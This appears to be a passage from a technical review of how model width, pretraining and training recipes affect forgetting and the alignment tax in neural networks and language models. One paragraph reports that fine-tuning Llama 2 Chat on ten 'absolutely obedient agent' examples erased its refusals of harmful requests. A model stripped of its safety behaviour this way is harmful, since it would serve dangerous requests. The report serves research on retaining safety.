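The wide networks also did better on each new task, so learning less is not why they forgot less. A badly chosen learning rate is also unlikely to have caused the difference, because the researchers tried a range of settings for every network and reported the best result.

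Forgetting depended on the network's shape as well as its number of parameters. A WideResNet with 10 layers and 3.7 million parameters lost 29.4 points to forgetting, while a narrower one with 28 layers and 3.6 million parameters lost 36.2. The two networks should be able to store about the same amount, so storage capacity is a poor explanation for the difference.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also argue that capacity alone cannot explain forgetting, because two models that can compute exactly the same functions may forget different amounts. A simple example has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. One model computes

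y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the other computes

y = a · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

The models *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and *y* = *a*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂) can both represent any weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the old task uses only *x*₁ and requires *y* = *x*₁, while the new task uses only *x*₂ and requires *y* = 2*x*₂. In the first model, training on the new task changes only *w*₂, so performance on the old task stays the same. Suppose the second model starts with *a* = 1, *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 0. Training it on the new task in small steps raises *a* to about 1.6 and *b*₂ to about 1.25, so on the old task it now outputs about 1.6*x*₁ instead of *x*₁. Although the two models have the same capacity, the second forgets because both tasks depend on *a*.

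The researchers suggest three reasons why wide networks forget less, and they found signs of all of them. One is that the gradients of different tasks are closer to right angles. After a small training step on a new task, the error on the old task changes by about

−η · (g_old · g_new),

where η is the learning rate and the *g*s are the gradients of the two tasks. At right angles, their product is zero and the step does no damage. Wide networks also had sparser gradients, meaning that a new task required noticeable changes to a smaller share of the weights. Finally, their weights moved less, relative to their original size.

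Orthogonal and sparse gradients fit the spare-capacity explanation, because the new task then disturbs less of what the old one depends on. Width itself must also be able to reduce the relative weight change. Lower curvature does not reduce how far the weights have to move, and latent skill cannot explain the smaller movement here, because these networks started from random weights and had no latent skill when training began.

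### Diminishing returns

In *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, Guha and Lakshman (2024) repeated the rotated-digit test with much wider networks. Each had a single hidden layer of 32 to 65,536 units. Forgetting fell from 37.7 points at a width of 32 to 31.2 at 2,048 and 26.6 at 32,768. Doubling the width again to 65,536 made no further difference.

They conclude that the benefit slows after a width of about 2,000. Each added unit does help less beyond that point, but each doubling still reduced forgetting by about one point until the width reached 32,768. Width helped less with other images. With rotated pictures of clothing, forgetting fell only from 46.0 to 44.6 points over the whole range of widths. With photos of house numbers, width made little difference in networks with one hidden layer and increased forgetting in those with two or three.

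Guha and Lakshman also derived an upper limit on how much a network's outputs for an old task can change. The limit is proportional to

W^(−β),

where *W* is the width and β depends on the data. They estimated β at 0.31 for the digits and 0.12 for the clothing. Halving the limit would therefore take about 9 times the width for the digits but more than 300 times for the clothing. The derivation assumes that the weights of wider networks move less. The researchers observed this in their experiments but did not prove it, so their result shows what would follow from the smaller movement without explaining it.

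### Lazy training and feature learning

Each unit in a wide network can change less because the change in output is spread across many units. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from *N* units, divided by √*N* so that it doesn't grow with width, and each contribution is about 1 in size. To raise the output by 1, each contribution has to rise by 1/√*N*, which is about 10% of its size with 100 units and 1% with 10,000.

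This is lazy training, in which a network learns a task while its features barely change. A feature is a pattern that a unit responds to, such as an edge in an image. In feature learning, also called rich training, the features change substantially.

A wide network does not have to be lazy. If its designers divide the sum by *N* instead of √*N* and raise the learning rate to match, each contribution has to rise by 1 at any width. Researchers call dividing by *N* the maximal update parameterization. They call dividing by √*N* the neural tangent parameterization, which is close to the default in common software.

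*The Importance of Being Lazy* compares these two scalings in image networks that learned several tasks in turn. It measures forgetting as the share of accuracy lost, so that a network isn't penalized for having learned more. Wider networks forgot less under the first scaling but not under the second, which keeps feature learning going at every width.

The study also varied a setting, γ₀, that moves training gradually between the two kinds. In the example, each contribution would have to rise by γ₀, so a value near 0 makes training lazy. At low values, the features hardly changed, forgetting was low, and extra width reduced it further. Above a threshold, the features changed much more, forgetting rose sharply, and extra width stopped helping. Very lazy networks learned each new task less well, so final accuracy in the study's two main tests was highest at a γ₀ of about 0.1, rather than closer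 to 0, at every width.

These results are a problem for the idea that extra width reduces forgetting simply by adding capacity. Networks of the same width have the same number of weights, and so the same capacity, under either scaling, yet extra width reduced forgetting under only one of them. The researchers also calculated how an infinitely wide network would behave on a small problem with 30 images of digits. With enough feature learning, even that network forgot a lot.

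A supporter of the spare-capacity explanation could answer that spare capacity helps only if training does not overwrite the old skills. An experiment by Guha and Lakshman supports this. They let each task use only a random tenth of the units, so any two tasks shared about 1% of the units. At a width of 16,384, forgetting on the rotated digits fell from 27.9 points to 0.2. The network had enough capacity for all five tasks, but ordinary training had not kept them separate. However, this method requires knowing which task each image belongs to, and an assistant's users do not label their requests by task.

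### Networks of practical width

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, asked whether the networks people use in practice are wide enough to benefit from lazy training. They found that two-layer networks were wide enough. As these networks became wider, they forgot less on the rotated digits, and their relative weight change approached zero.

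Results differed for ten-layer WideResNets. The wider ones forgot less when trained with only a few passes through the data for each task, but extra width no longer reduced forgetting when the researchers trained them fully on each task. The weights also moved a long way, even in networks wider than those in common use. According to Wenger and colleagues, wider networks forgot less after short training mainly because they had learned each task less well and so had less to forget.

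That explanation does not fit the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose wider networks learned each task better. As their WideResNets got wider, forgetting fell even as a share of the accuracy reached, from about 46% to 34%. *The Importance of Being Lazy* offers a more convincing way to reconcile the two studies. It repeated the experiment by Wenger and colleagues and found that longer training and fairly high learning rates make a network less lazy. Extra width may therefore reduce forgetting in short training runs but not in long ones.

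A theoretical result shows how much width it could take to make up for longer training. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, studied a simple network with one hidden layer in the lazy regime. Their upper limit on forgetting includes the term

η²T²K² / √m,

where η is the learning rate, *T* the number of training steps per task, *K* the number of later tasks and *m* the width. Training for twice as many steps makes this term four times as large, so the network would have to be 16 times as wide to cancel the increase. The limit also has two terms that do not depend on width, one of which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Even in a lazy network, then, the result does not guarantee that width alone will prevent forgetting.

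Language models also have many layers, which makes it harder to reach the lazy regime through width. In one result that Wenger and colleagues cite, the width needed to guarantee that regime grows with the sixth power of the number of layers, so doubling the layers would require 64 times the width. In the 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, width grew only in proportion to the number of layers, so the larger models were further from the lazy regime by this standard.

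But the theoretical result gives a sufficient width, and a much smaller one might be enough. It also applies to networks that start from random weights. Post-training starts from a trained model and often uses a low learning rate, so it could be lazy at any width.

### Size after pretraining

Bai and colleagues suggested that large models resist forgetting, based on experiments in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022). Ramasesh and colleagues pretrained image networks on about 14 million labelled pictures, then taught them two new tasks in turn, each of which involved telling apart five kinds of object. While learning the second task, a network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

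Networks that started from random weights forgot more than pretrained ones, and size gave them no clear advantage. The pretrained networks might have forgotten less only because they had learned the first task better, so the researchers stopped training them on that task when they reached the same accuracy as the randomly initialized networks. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and the larger ones forgot least.

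Ramasesh and colleagues also measured how much the networks' internal representations of different kinds of object overlapped, with 0 meaning that the representations are at right angles. In one 101-layer network, the average overlap was 0.907 after training from random weights and 0.466 with pretraining. Overlap fell further as pretrained networks grew, but showed no clear trend with size in networks trained from random weights. The lower overlap may partly explain the lower forgetting. However, earlier work by Ramasesh and others had found that forgetting is worst at intermediate overlap, so a fall from 0.907 to 0.466 would not necessarily reduce forgetting by itself.

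These results favour the latent-skill explanation over spare capacity, because the extra weights reduced forgetting only when the network had already learned useful features. Longer pretraining also reduced forgetting. If pretraining mainly used up spare capacity, more of it should have increased forgetting, as it did in the language models that Marek and colleagues trained on English and then Spanish.

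But Marek and colleagues tested how well models retained what they had learned in pretraining, which is also what matters for the alignment tax, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues tested a task learned *after* pretraining. Longer pretraining could make a later task easier to retain while making the pretrained abilities easier to damage.

Ramasesh and colleagues also did not test width on its own. The networks they trained both with and without pretraining differed only in the number of layers, while the others, which used the transformer design common in language models, differed in both width and depth. The lack of a size effect without pretraining therefore does not contradict Mirzadeh and colleagues, who also found that extra layers did not help. In preliminary tests on language models, Ramasesh and colleagues report similar behaviour, but the improvement did not follow the pattern they saw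 with images, where error fell roughly in inverse proportion to model size.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* suggests how pretraining and width could work together. In one of its tests, each task contained many kinds of object, and the first task seems to have taught the network features it could reuse. The network then became effectively lazy, meaning that its features changed little during later tasks, even with settings that normally encourage feature learning. Width again reduced forgetting. If language models behave the same way, latent skill could allow a large model to benefit from its width.

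### Does width remove a conflict with truthfulness?

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) makes a stronger claim about width in language models. Amin compared scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation for a text, with scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer wrongly. In the eight Pythia base models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the two scores moved in opposite directions as the models grew, with a correlation of −0.989 (−1 would be a perfect opposite relationship). After Amin divided both scores by model width, the correlation became +0.963. It also changed from negative to positive in four other model families. Amin concludes that wider models can reduce or remove the alignment tax.

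The evidence does not support this conclusion, because correlations between the scores of base models do not measure what alignment training costs.

Dividing by width can also create the positive correlation by itself. Take three models with these invented scores:

| Width | Score A | Score B | A divided by width | B divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | 20 | 19 |
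| 4 | 50 | 36 | 12.5 | 9 |

The original scores have a correlation of −1. After the division, both fall steadily and their correlation is about +0.99. This would happen even if width had no effect on the models, and dividing by any other number that doubles from one model to the next would give the same result.

Amin acknowledges that a shared denominator can produce a false correlation, and offers as support a separate test of the output projection, the step that turns a model's internal state into scores for each possible next token. Amin measured how similar a model's average internal states were for reasoning and truthfulness prompts. In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, the similarity fell from 0.725 before the projection to 0.639 after it, and a wider projection raised it to 0.805. This test avoids the problem with the denominator, but it doesn't measure whether the model's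 answers are truthful. The similarity also fell in only one of the three models compared, while the ordinary projection increased it in the other two, one smaller and one larger.

Another of Amin's comparisons suggests that training matters more than width. On a similar measure, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.025, while a Qwen3 model of about the same size scored 0.830. Amin attributes the difference to better-chosen training data but notes that other parts of the training also changed. If the data were responsible, the result would fit the latent-skill explanation better than the spare-capacity one, although this comparison does not measure an alignment tax either.

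None of these experiments applied alignment training to language models that differ only in width. The closest evidence comes from image networks that learned a series of similar tasks, usually starting from random weights. It suggests that width would reduce the alignment tax only if the training left a model's internal features mostly unchanged.

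## How much weight change does a change in behaviour take?

Preference training can change how a model answers while moving its weight vector by about a thousandth of its length. For the same relative movement, training also changes a large model's outputs more than a small one's. Both findings are consistent with latent skill, but extra width alone can produce the difference between large and small models, and the training recipe can matter as much as model size or more. Weight change is also a poor guide to forgetting. The change in a model's outputs on the new task is a better guide, although the clearest evidence for this comes from a single small network.

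### Why the same change looks smaller in a wider model

If a large model's weights changed proportionally less than a small model's to reach the same level of alignment, the reason would seem to be that the large model already had the needed skills, since spare capacity does not reduce how much the weights have to change.

The flaw is that relative weight change also depends on width. A layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs has *n*² weights. Developers often start training with weights of typical size about 1/√*n* to keep the outputs about as large as the inputs. The norm of the weights is then about √(*n*² · 1/*n*) = √*n*.

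Suppose each input has a size of about 1, and post-training has to change every output by *c*. The smallest update that achieves this changes each weight by *c*/*n*, with signs chosen so that the *n* changes feeding an output all push it the same way and add up to *c*. This is a rank-one update, meaning that every row in the table of changes is a multiple of the same row. Its norm is √(*n*² · *c*²/*n*²) = *c*, so

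relative weight change = c / √n.

With *c* = 0.1, the relative weight change is 0.31% at a width of 1,024 and 0.16% at a width of 4,096. Quadrupling the width halves the relative weight change, even though the outputs change by the same amount and neither layer has any latent skill.

The obvious remedy is to multiply by √*n*, but that may overcorrect. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, studied the same arithmetic in pretraining, where it underlies a common rule for setting the learning rate of wide models. They write it as

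relative output change = (update alignment / weight alignment) · relative weight change.

Alignment measures how closely the pattern of an update, or of the weights, matches the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank-one update above has an alignment of 1, and random weights have an alignment of about 1/√*n*. The ratio of the two is about √*n*, which gives the result above.

In the Llama-style language models that Kosson and colleagues trained, the ratio depended on width only at the very start of training. It soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide models, so after that a given relative weight change had about the same relative effect at either width.

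One reason is that each update combines contributions from many tokens. A token's own contribution strongly affects its output. If the other tokens' contributions are unrelated to it, each has an effect only 1/√*n* as large in a layer with *n* inputs, but the effects of *B* such tokens add up randomly to about √(*B*/*n*) times the effect of the token's own contribution. With about a million tokens per batch and at most 6,144 inputs per layer, this interference would be about 13 times as strong as the token's own effect. The second reason is that after long training, the weights consist mostly of earlier updates, so they may match the inputs about as well as a new update does.

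Post-training starts from trained weights, so the second reason probably applies from the first step. The first reason may not apply, because training a model to be polite could push thousands of tokens in similar directions, which would keep the update well aligned. The right correction for post-training could therefore be anything from none to the full √*n*.

### Comparing an update with a random one

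Another approach is to measure how much more an update changes a model's outputs than a random update of the same size would. Shiromani calls this leverage.

Shiromani calculates how much an update would change the raw score behind each token's probability, at every position in a text of about 51,000 tokens from web pages, chats, mathematics and code. For a small update, the KL divergence at one position is about

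KL ≈ ½ · Var(s),

where *s* is the list of score changes and Var is their variance, with each token weighted by its original probability. Suppose "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, and the update raises one score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. The variance is 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.005 nats. If both scores rose by 0.1, the variance would be zero, which is right because the probabilities would stay the same.

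The next step averages this over the text and divides by the square of the relative weight change *r*, because doubling a small update quadruples the divergence:

c(update) = average KL / r²

The last step repeats the calculation for random updates to the same model and divides one result by the other:

leverage = c(update) / c(random update)

In a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, a random update that moved the weights by 0.1% would change the outputs by about 0.0001 nats per token. Preference training that moved the weights equally far changed the outputs by about 0.017 nats per token, a leverage of about 177 over the random update.

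Shiromani measured the updates between publicly released versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training stage | Relative weight change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on sample answers | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| Reinforcement learning after preference training | 0.07–0.11% | 410–665 |
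| Preference training | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 |

Preference training here means direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

Supervised fine-tuning moved these models' weights more than a hundred times as far as the later stages did, and leverage depends heavily on distance. A difference in leverage therefore isn't enough to show that supervised fine-tuning teaches new skills while the later stages elicit existing ones.

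### Distance, recipe and rounding

In controlled runs on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, leverage fell as training moved the weights further. During one supervised fine-tuning run, the relative weight change grew from 0.024% to 0.13% and leverage fell from 267 to 35. At constant leverage, moving the weights 5.4 times as far would have multiplied the KL divergence by 29, but by the formula above it grew only about fourfold. Leverage also fell with distance in preference training, though more slowly. When each method had moved the weights by about 0.1%, preference training had only two to four times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning. Much of the gap between the two methods in the table could therefore come from how far each one moved the weights.

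Reinforcement learning on school mathematics was an exception. Its leverage stayed between 200 and 320 during the 150 steps that Shiromani ran.

Measurements from pretraining suggest one reason for the decline. When Olmo 3 was pretrained, leverage on ordinary prose was between 3.9 and 15 over 814 steps, but between 0.6 and 1.5 over 30,000 steps or more, about the same as for a random update. Shiromani explains this with a model in which the randomness of the training batches makes the weights wander equally in all directions, which adds to the distance but has little effect on the outputs. The explanation is incomplete, because some long stretches still had a leverage of up to 25 on mathematics and code. But if the weights also wander in long post-training runs, a model that trains for more steps will seem to need a larger weight change than it does.

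Leverage also depends on the training recipe. Shiromani removed components of the released preference recipe for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model one at a time to find out why it had so much more leverage than a plain recipe. Most of the advantage came from combining a loss that corrects for answer length with a batch size of 128. At a weight change of 0.04%, that loss had a leverage of about 2,200 with 128 answer pairs per batch but only 500 with 8. The choice of training data changed leverage by about a factor of two.

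The number format used to store weights can also distort the comparison. Many researchers save memory with bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which rounding erases any training step smaller than roughly 1/512 to 1/256 of the weight. When the training program kept no higher-precision copy of the weights, 36–46% of the weights in the 0.5-billion-parameter model never changed at the highest of three learning rates, and 99% never changed at the lowest. At equal distances, leverage was 1.8 to 7.3 times lower than with 32-bit copies. Since large models are usually trained at lower learning rates, rounding could make their weight changes look smaller for reasons unrelated to skill.

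### Do larger models get more from each weight change?

Shiromani also ran the same training on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. At the same relative weight change, leverage in this model was 4 to 6 times that in the 0.5-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning, and 1.1 to 2.7 times with preference training. For example, when preference training had moved the weights by about 0.3%, leverage was 92 in the small model and 227 in the large one. Each result for the large model comes from a single run.

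Width could account for much of this. An update with norm *u* to the *n*-by-*n* layer changes each weight by about *u*/*n*. If the changes are random, the *n* contributions to an output partly cancel, and the output changes by about √*n* · *u*/*n* = *u*/√*n*. If the changes are perfectly aligned with the input, the contributions add up to *u*. The aligned update changes the outputs √*n* times as much, and since KL divergence grows with the square of that change, the aligned update has a leverage of *n*.

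The small model has a width of 896 and the large one 3,584, so if updates were perfectly aligned, width alone would give the large model four times the leverage. That is close to the increase for supervised fine-tuning and more than the increase for preference training.

This is a rough estimate, not a published result. Real updates are not perfectly aligned, and the leverages measured in the controlled runs were mostly well below the widths. The ratio of four holds only if both models fall short of perfect alignment by the same factor. If the updates behave as they did late in pretraining in Kosson and colleagues' experiments, width has no effect and something else must explain the whole increase. Leverage can also exceed width. It was 22,570 in the preference training of Tülu 3, a model with a width of 4,096. The simple calculation also ignores the leverage an update can gain by changing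 the outputs that most affect the next-token probabilities.

The effect of model size is small compared with the differences between training recipes. At the same distance, the preference updates of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 had 3 to 73 times the leverage of the controlled runs on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A comparison of released models of different sizes would therefore mostly reflect differences in their developers' methods.

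Even a real increase in leverage with model size would not necessarily indicate latent skill. Leverage is a ratio, so it can rise because training has more effect or because random updates have less. A larger effect from training could be a sign of latent skill, but a smaller effect from random updates is a form of robustness and fits spare capacity better.

Leverage also counts every change in the outputs, whether or not the developers wanted it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics gave the Olmo 3 base model a leverage of 4,356 on a short mathematics text and 235 on Wikipedia text, so the change was fairly well targeted. The supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct had a leverage of 5.1 on the mathematics text and 10 on Wikipedia text. The changes on Wikipedia text may be harmless differences in style, but they may also be forgetting. High leverage in a large model could therefore mean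 either that the model learns quickly or that it is easily damaged.

### Random changes that improve a model

Random updates can improve a model's task scores, even though their average leverage is only 1. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of post-trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They repeated this many times and counted how often a task score rose by at least a given margin. Such improvements became steadily more common as model size increased. Small models mostly got worse, while large ones had many improved versions nearby.

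Gan and Isola used random weight changes as a training method. They tried thousands of changes, kept the 50 best models and chose each answer by a vote among them. In most tests this matched or beat standard post-training with a similar amount of computation, although the standard results usually came from a single model. The best of the 50 models did substantially worse on its own.

The method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics to 86.7%, but part of the gain was superficial. Of the improvement, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

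The method barely worked on untrained networks of any size. In a simpler experiment, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves such as waves and straight lines. Without pretraining, random changes to its weights hardly affected its predictions. After learning only straight lines, it predicted lines almost perfectly, and the changes gave little variety. The changes produced a wide range of curves, including good continuations of a new line, only after the network had learned several kinds of curve. This supports the latent-skill explanation, because what the network had learned determined which behaviours small weight changes could produce.

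But the trend with size does not show whether larger models are more responsive or more robust. Suppose a random change alters a score by

G · Z − L,

where *Z* is a random number from a standard bell curve, *G* is how strongly the score responds to the weights, and *L* is the average damage from disturbing them. The score rises when *Z* is greater than *L*/*G*. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 2, this happens 2.3% of the time. Doubling *G* raises the success rate to 16%, and so does halving *L*. A larger model could have more useful changes nearby because it responds more strongly or because noise harms it less. *L* also refers to damage on the task being tested, whereas the alignment tax concerns damage to other abilities.

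The same noise may disturb larger models more. If typical weights shrink as 1/√*n*, noise of 0.005 is about 15% of a typical weight in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 30% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Small models would then have done worse despite a milder disturbance, which would be some evidence that large models are more robust. However, trained weights may not follow this rule.

Gan and Isola also found that changes that helped with one task often hurt another. They ranked the randomly changed models on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. The larger the original model, the less the rankings agreed across tasks. This could mean that larger models lose more of their other skills when one improves, but rankings do not show how many points they lose. Reporting the losses on the other six tasks for each successful change would have come closer to measuring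 a tax.

### One push for every input

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, see such random successes as a sign that pretrained models already hold many skills, and that adapting a model only makes it use one of them. To test this, they examined the list of numbers that a trained LoRA adapter adds to the model's internal calculations for each input. They split it into an average over all inputs and a remainder that depends on the input, then kept only the average. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this preserved a mean of 85% of the improvement.

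They then trained this kind of change directly. Their "shift adapter" adds one fixed list of numbers to each layer's output, whatever the input. Its average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unadapted models. Because these numbers are the same for every question, any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from computation the original model could already do.

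This is better evidence for latent skill than a small number of trained parameters, because it restricts what those parameters can do. The evidence is still limited, because LoRA does not depend entirely on a fixed shift. Removing the average and keeping only the remainder preserved 61% of LoRA's improvement, and two other ways of removing the average preserved 75% and 84%. Either part can therefore produce most of the gain.

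A fixed push can also add information. In one test, models had to learn an arbitrary table linking words to answers, which they could not have known from pretraining. The shift adapter learned it as well as LoRA did. Gröger and colleagues therefore count a skill as already present only if the push works on inputs the model did not see in training.

One of their measurements is weaker evidence than it looks. LoRA moved the models' internal states in nearly the same direction for every input, with an average cosine of 0.91 to the shared direction on the 17 tasks. But a LoRA with *random* weights reached 0.84, probably because the internal states for different inputs are already similar.

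The shift adapter scored within 1.1 percentage points of LoRA on every model, from 0.5 to 26 billion parameters, so even small models seem to have these skills in latent form. This is evidence against the idea that latent skill comes only with size, though most of the tasks were multiple-choice or classification questions rather than tests of assistant behaviour.

These results suggest that random changes may sometimes succeed because a skill can become active anywhere within a region of internal states, and random changes would find a wide region more often than a narrow one. A wide region is also harder to leave. If larger models have wider regions, they would reach new skills more easily (responsiveness) and lose old ones less easily (robustness), so the width of the regions can't separate the two.

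### What predicts forgetting

Weight changes are hard to interpret, so it makes sense to look at the outputs. *RL's Razor* compared several measures of change to see which best predicted forgetting. It used a three-layer network that first learned from 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. When shown an even digit, the network could name any even digit, and likewise for odd digits, so many different patterns of answers were equally correct. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

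They used several training methods and a wide range of learning rates, with about 500 models per method. For each measure, they fitted a curve to predict forgetting:

| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, D(old‖new) | 96% |
| KL divergence on the new task, D(new‖old) | 93% |
| Size of the change in internal activations | 52–55% |
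| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 58% |
| Weight change, spectral norm (the most it can stretch an input) | 58% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |

The KL divergence measured only on the new task predicted losses on the old one. Training on two different sets of correct labels led to different amounts of forgetting, but the results lay on the same curve when plotted against KL divergence. The researchers also calculated which correct answers were closest to the network's original ones. Training the network to imitate those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the answers the network learned seemed to matter more than the training method.

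Surprisingly, weighting the weight change by importance to the old task did not work better, even though the formula for the tax also combines the update with the old task's sensitivity. One possible reason is that such weightings often treat each weight separately. Shiromani replaced the signs in the preference update of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with random ones. Each weight changed by as much as before, but the update's effect on the outputs, measured in KL divergence, fell about a thousandfold. Most of the original effect therefore came from how the changes worked together, which a measure that treats each weight separately can miss.

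In language models the relationship was weaker: KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers attribute this to noise in estimating both quantities, but other factors could also contribute. They do not know why a shift on the new task disturbs old knowledge, but suggest interference and limited capacity as possible causes.

*RL's Razor* also tested whether model size changes the trade-off between learning and forgetting. The researchers used imitation to teach Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer chemistry questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off looked the same at every size, and high accuracy on the new task always came with substantial forgetting. This fits the other evidence that size matters less above a few billion parameters. However, all three models had already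 gone through post-training, and the experiment does not show whether one curve links KL divergence to forgetting at all three sizes.

If larger models forgot less only because their outputs changed less on the new task, their results would lie on the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence as those of small models, but further down. That would favour the explanation that the skills were already present. If they forgot less at the same KL divergence, something else would be protecting their old abilities.

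### Measures for a fair comparison across sizes

Comparing models of different sizes requires at least three measurements at the same level of alignment: how far the outputs moved on the new task, how much the old skills suffered, and how far the weights moved. Suppose a large model has half the tax of a small one, for one of three reasons. These invented numbers use the approximation that, for small updates, both output change and damage grow with the square of the weight change:

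| Model | Relative weight change | Output change on the new task | Damage to old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Large, starts closer to the target | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Large, responds more strongly | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Large, less easily damaged | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The change in a model's outputs, measured by KL divergence, can show whether the model started closer to the target behaviour, and it needs no correction for the model's width. But it should be measured after a training method that keeps the model close to the original. If the model were instead trained to imitate sample answers, the KL divergence would partly reflect which answers were chosen.

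Weight change is the only measurement that separates a more responsive model from a more robust one, and width distorts it. The safest solution is to compare models of the same width. For models of different widths, researchers could measure how well the updates and the original weights align with the inputs, as Kosson and colleagues did, and correct for the actual difference instead of assuming a factor of √*n*. The models should be trained the same way, except for a learning rate suited to each, with 32-bit copies of the weights so that small changes aren't lost.

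Leverage is useful if researchers calculate it separately for text that shows the new behaviour and text that tests old skills. They should also report the effects of the trained and random updates, because the ratio alone can hide robustness. If a large model were half as sensitive as a small one to *every* weight change, both effects would halve and the two models would have the same leverage, even though each step did half as much damage to the large model.

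## Are lost abilities overwritten or only harder to reach?

Much of what a language model seems to forget during fine-tuning remains in the model, at least at first. In several experiments, brief retraining or a simple edit to the weights restored most of an ability that had nearly vanished from the model's answers. This counts against the idea that new training overwrites old abilities because the model has no spare capacity. But it doesn't show that the new behaviour was already present before fine-tuning, because old abilities can survive even when a model learns something entirely new.

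### The recovery test

If post-training overwrites an old ability, the model should have to learn it again at roughly the original cost. If post-training only changes what the model does by default, a prompt, a few examples or a little retraining should restore the ability. One way to express the result is

recoverable share = (score after recovery − score after training) / (score before training − score after training).

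If a model falls from 70 points to 50 and then climbs back to 65, the recoverable share is 75%.

Retraining meant to recover a lost ability can also teach it anew. To guard against this, researchers can test the model on facts that the retraining did not cover, such as birthdays, since one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. Or they can give the same retraining to a model that never had the ability and compare how fast the two improve.

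As a rule of thumb, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) treats forgetting as "spurious", or only apparent, if minimal fine-tuning reverses it, often with just 50 to 100 examples. A fixed number of examples suits some abilities better than others, because 50 might be enough to teach a model a new answer format but not a language.

### Old abilities that came back

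In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) first examined a case where a model lost its safety. They trained Llama 2 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Its score on a test of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised it to about 99%. Ten refusals could hardly teach a model to recognize every kind of harmful request, so most of that ability had probably survived. However, a model that had learned to refuse everything would also do well on this test.

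The main experiment used invented people so that the researchers could control what the model knew. They pretrained a model on short biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the old facts had survived by taking copies of the model from different points in this training, retraining each for one pass on half of the old questions, and testing it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly 100% right, and a copy from the end of training still got 96%. A lenient test cannot explain the recovery, because they counted a recovered answer only if all of it was correct, whereas they had measured the earlier fall by the first token alone. The retraining could not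 have taught the model the facts in the other half, although half of the old questions is a lot of retraining.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model kept its knowledge but lost the ability to apply it to the old task. The first 150 steps of training on the new task changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions had, which suggests they mostly undid that training. Freezing the model's bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%.

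*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) offers an earlier explanation. A language model must infer its task from the text. According to the summary of this work in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning skews that inference rather than erasing the model's capabilities. For example, a model fine-tuned on legal questions might treat a chemistry question as a legal one. A different prompt can then restore the lost ability. Because a prompt doesn't change the weights, this is strong evidence that the ability survived, provided the prompt itself doesn't teach it.

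### A shift that hides many facts at once

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found one way that training can hide facts without erasing them. They pretrained a model on two groups of invented people whose details, such as home towns, came from two separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, then partly recovered even though the model never saw those people again, and then slowly declined.

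The researchers split the change in the model's scores for possible answers into two parts:

change in scores = common shift + change specific to each fact.

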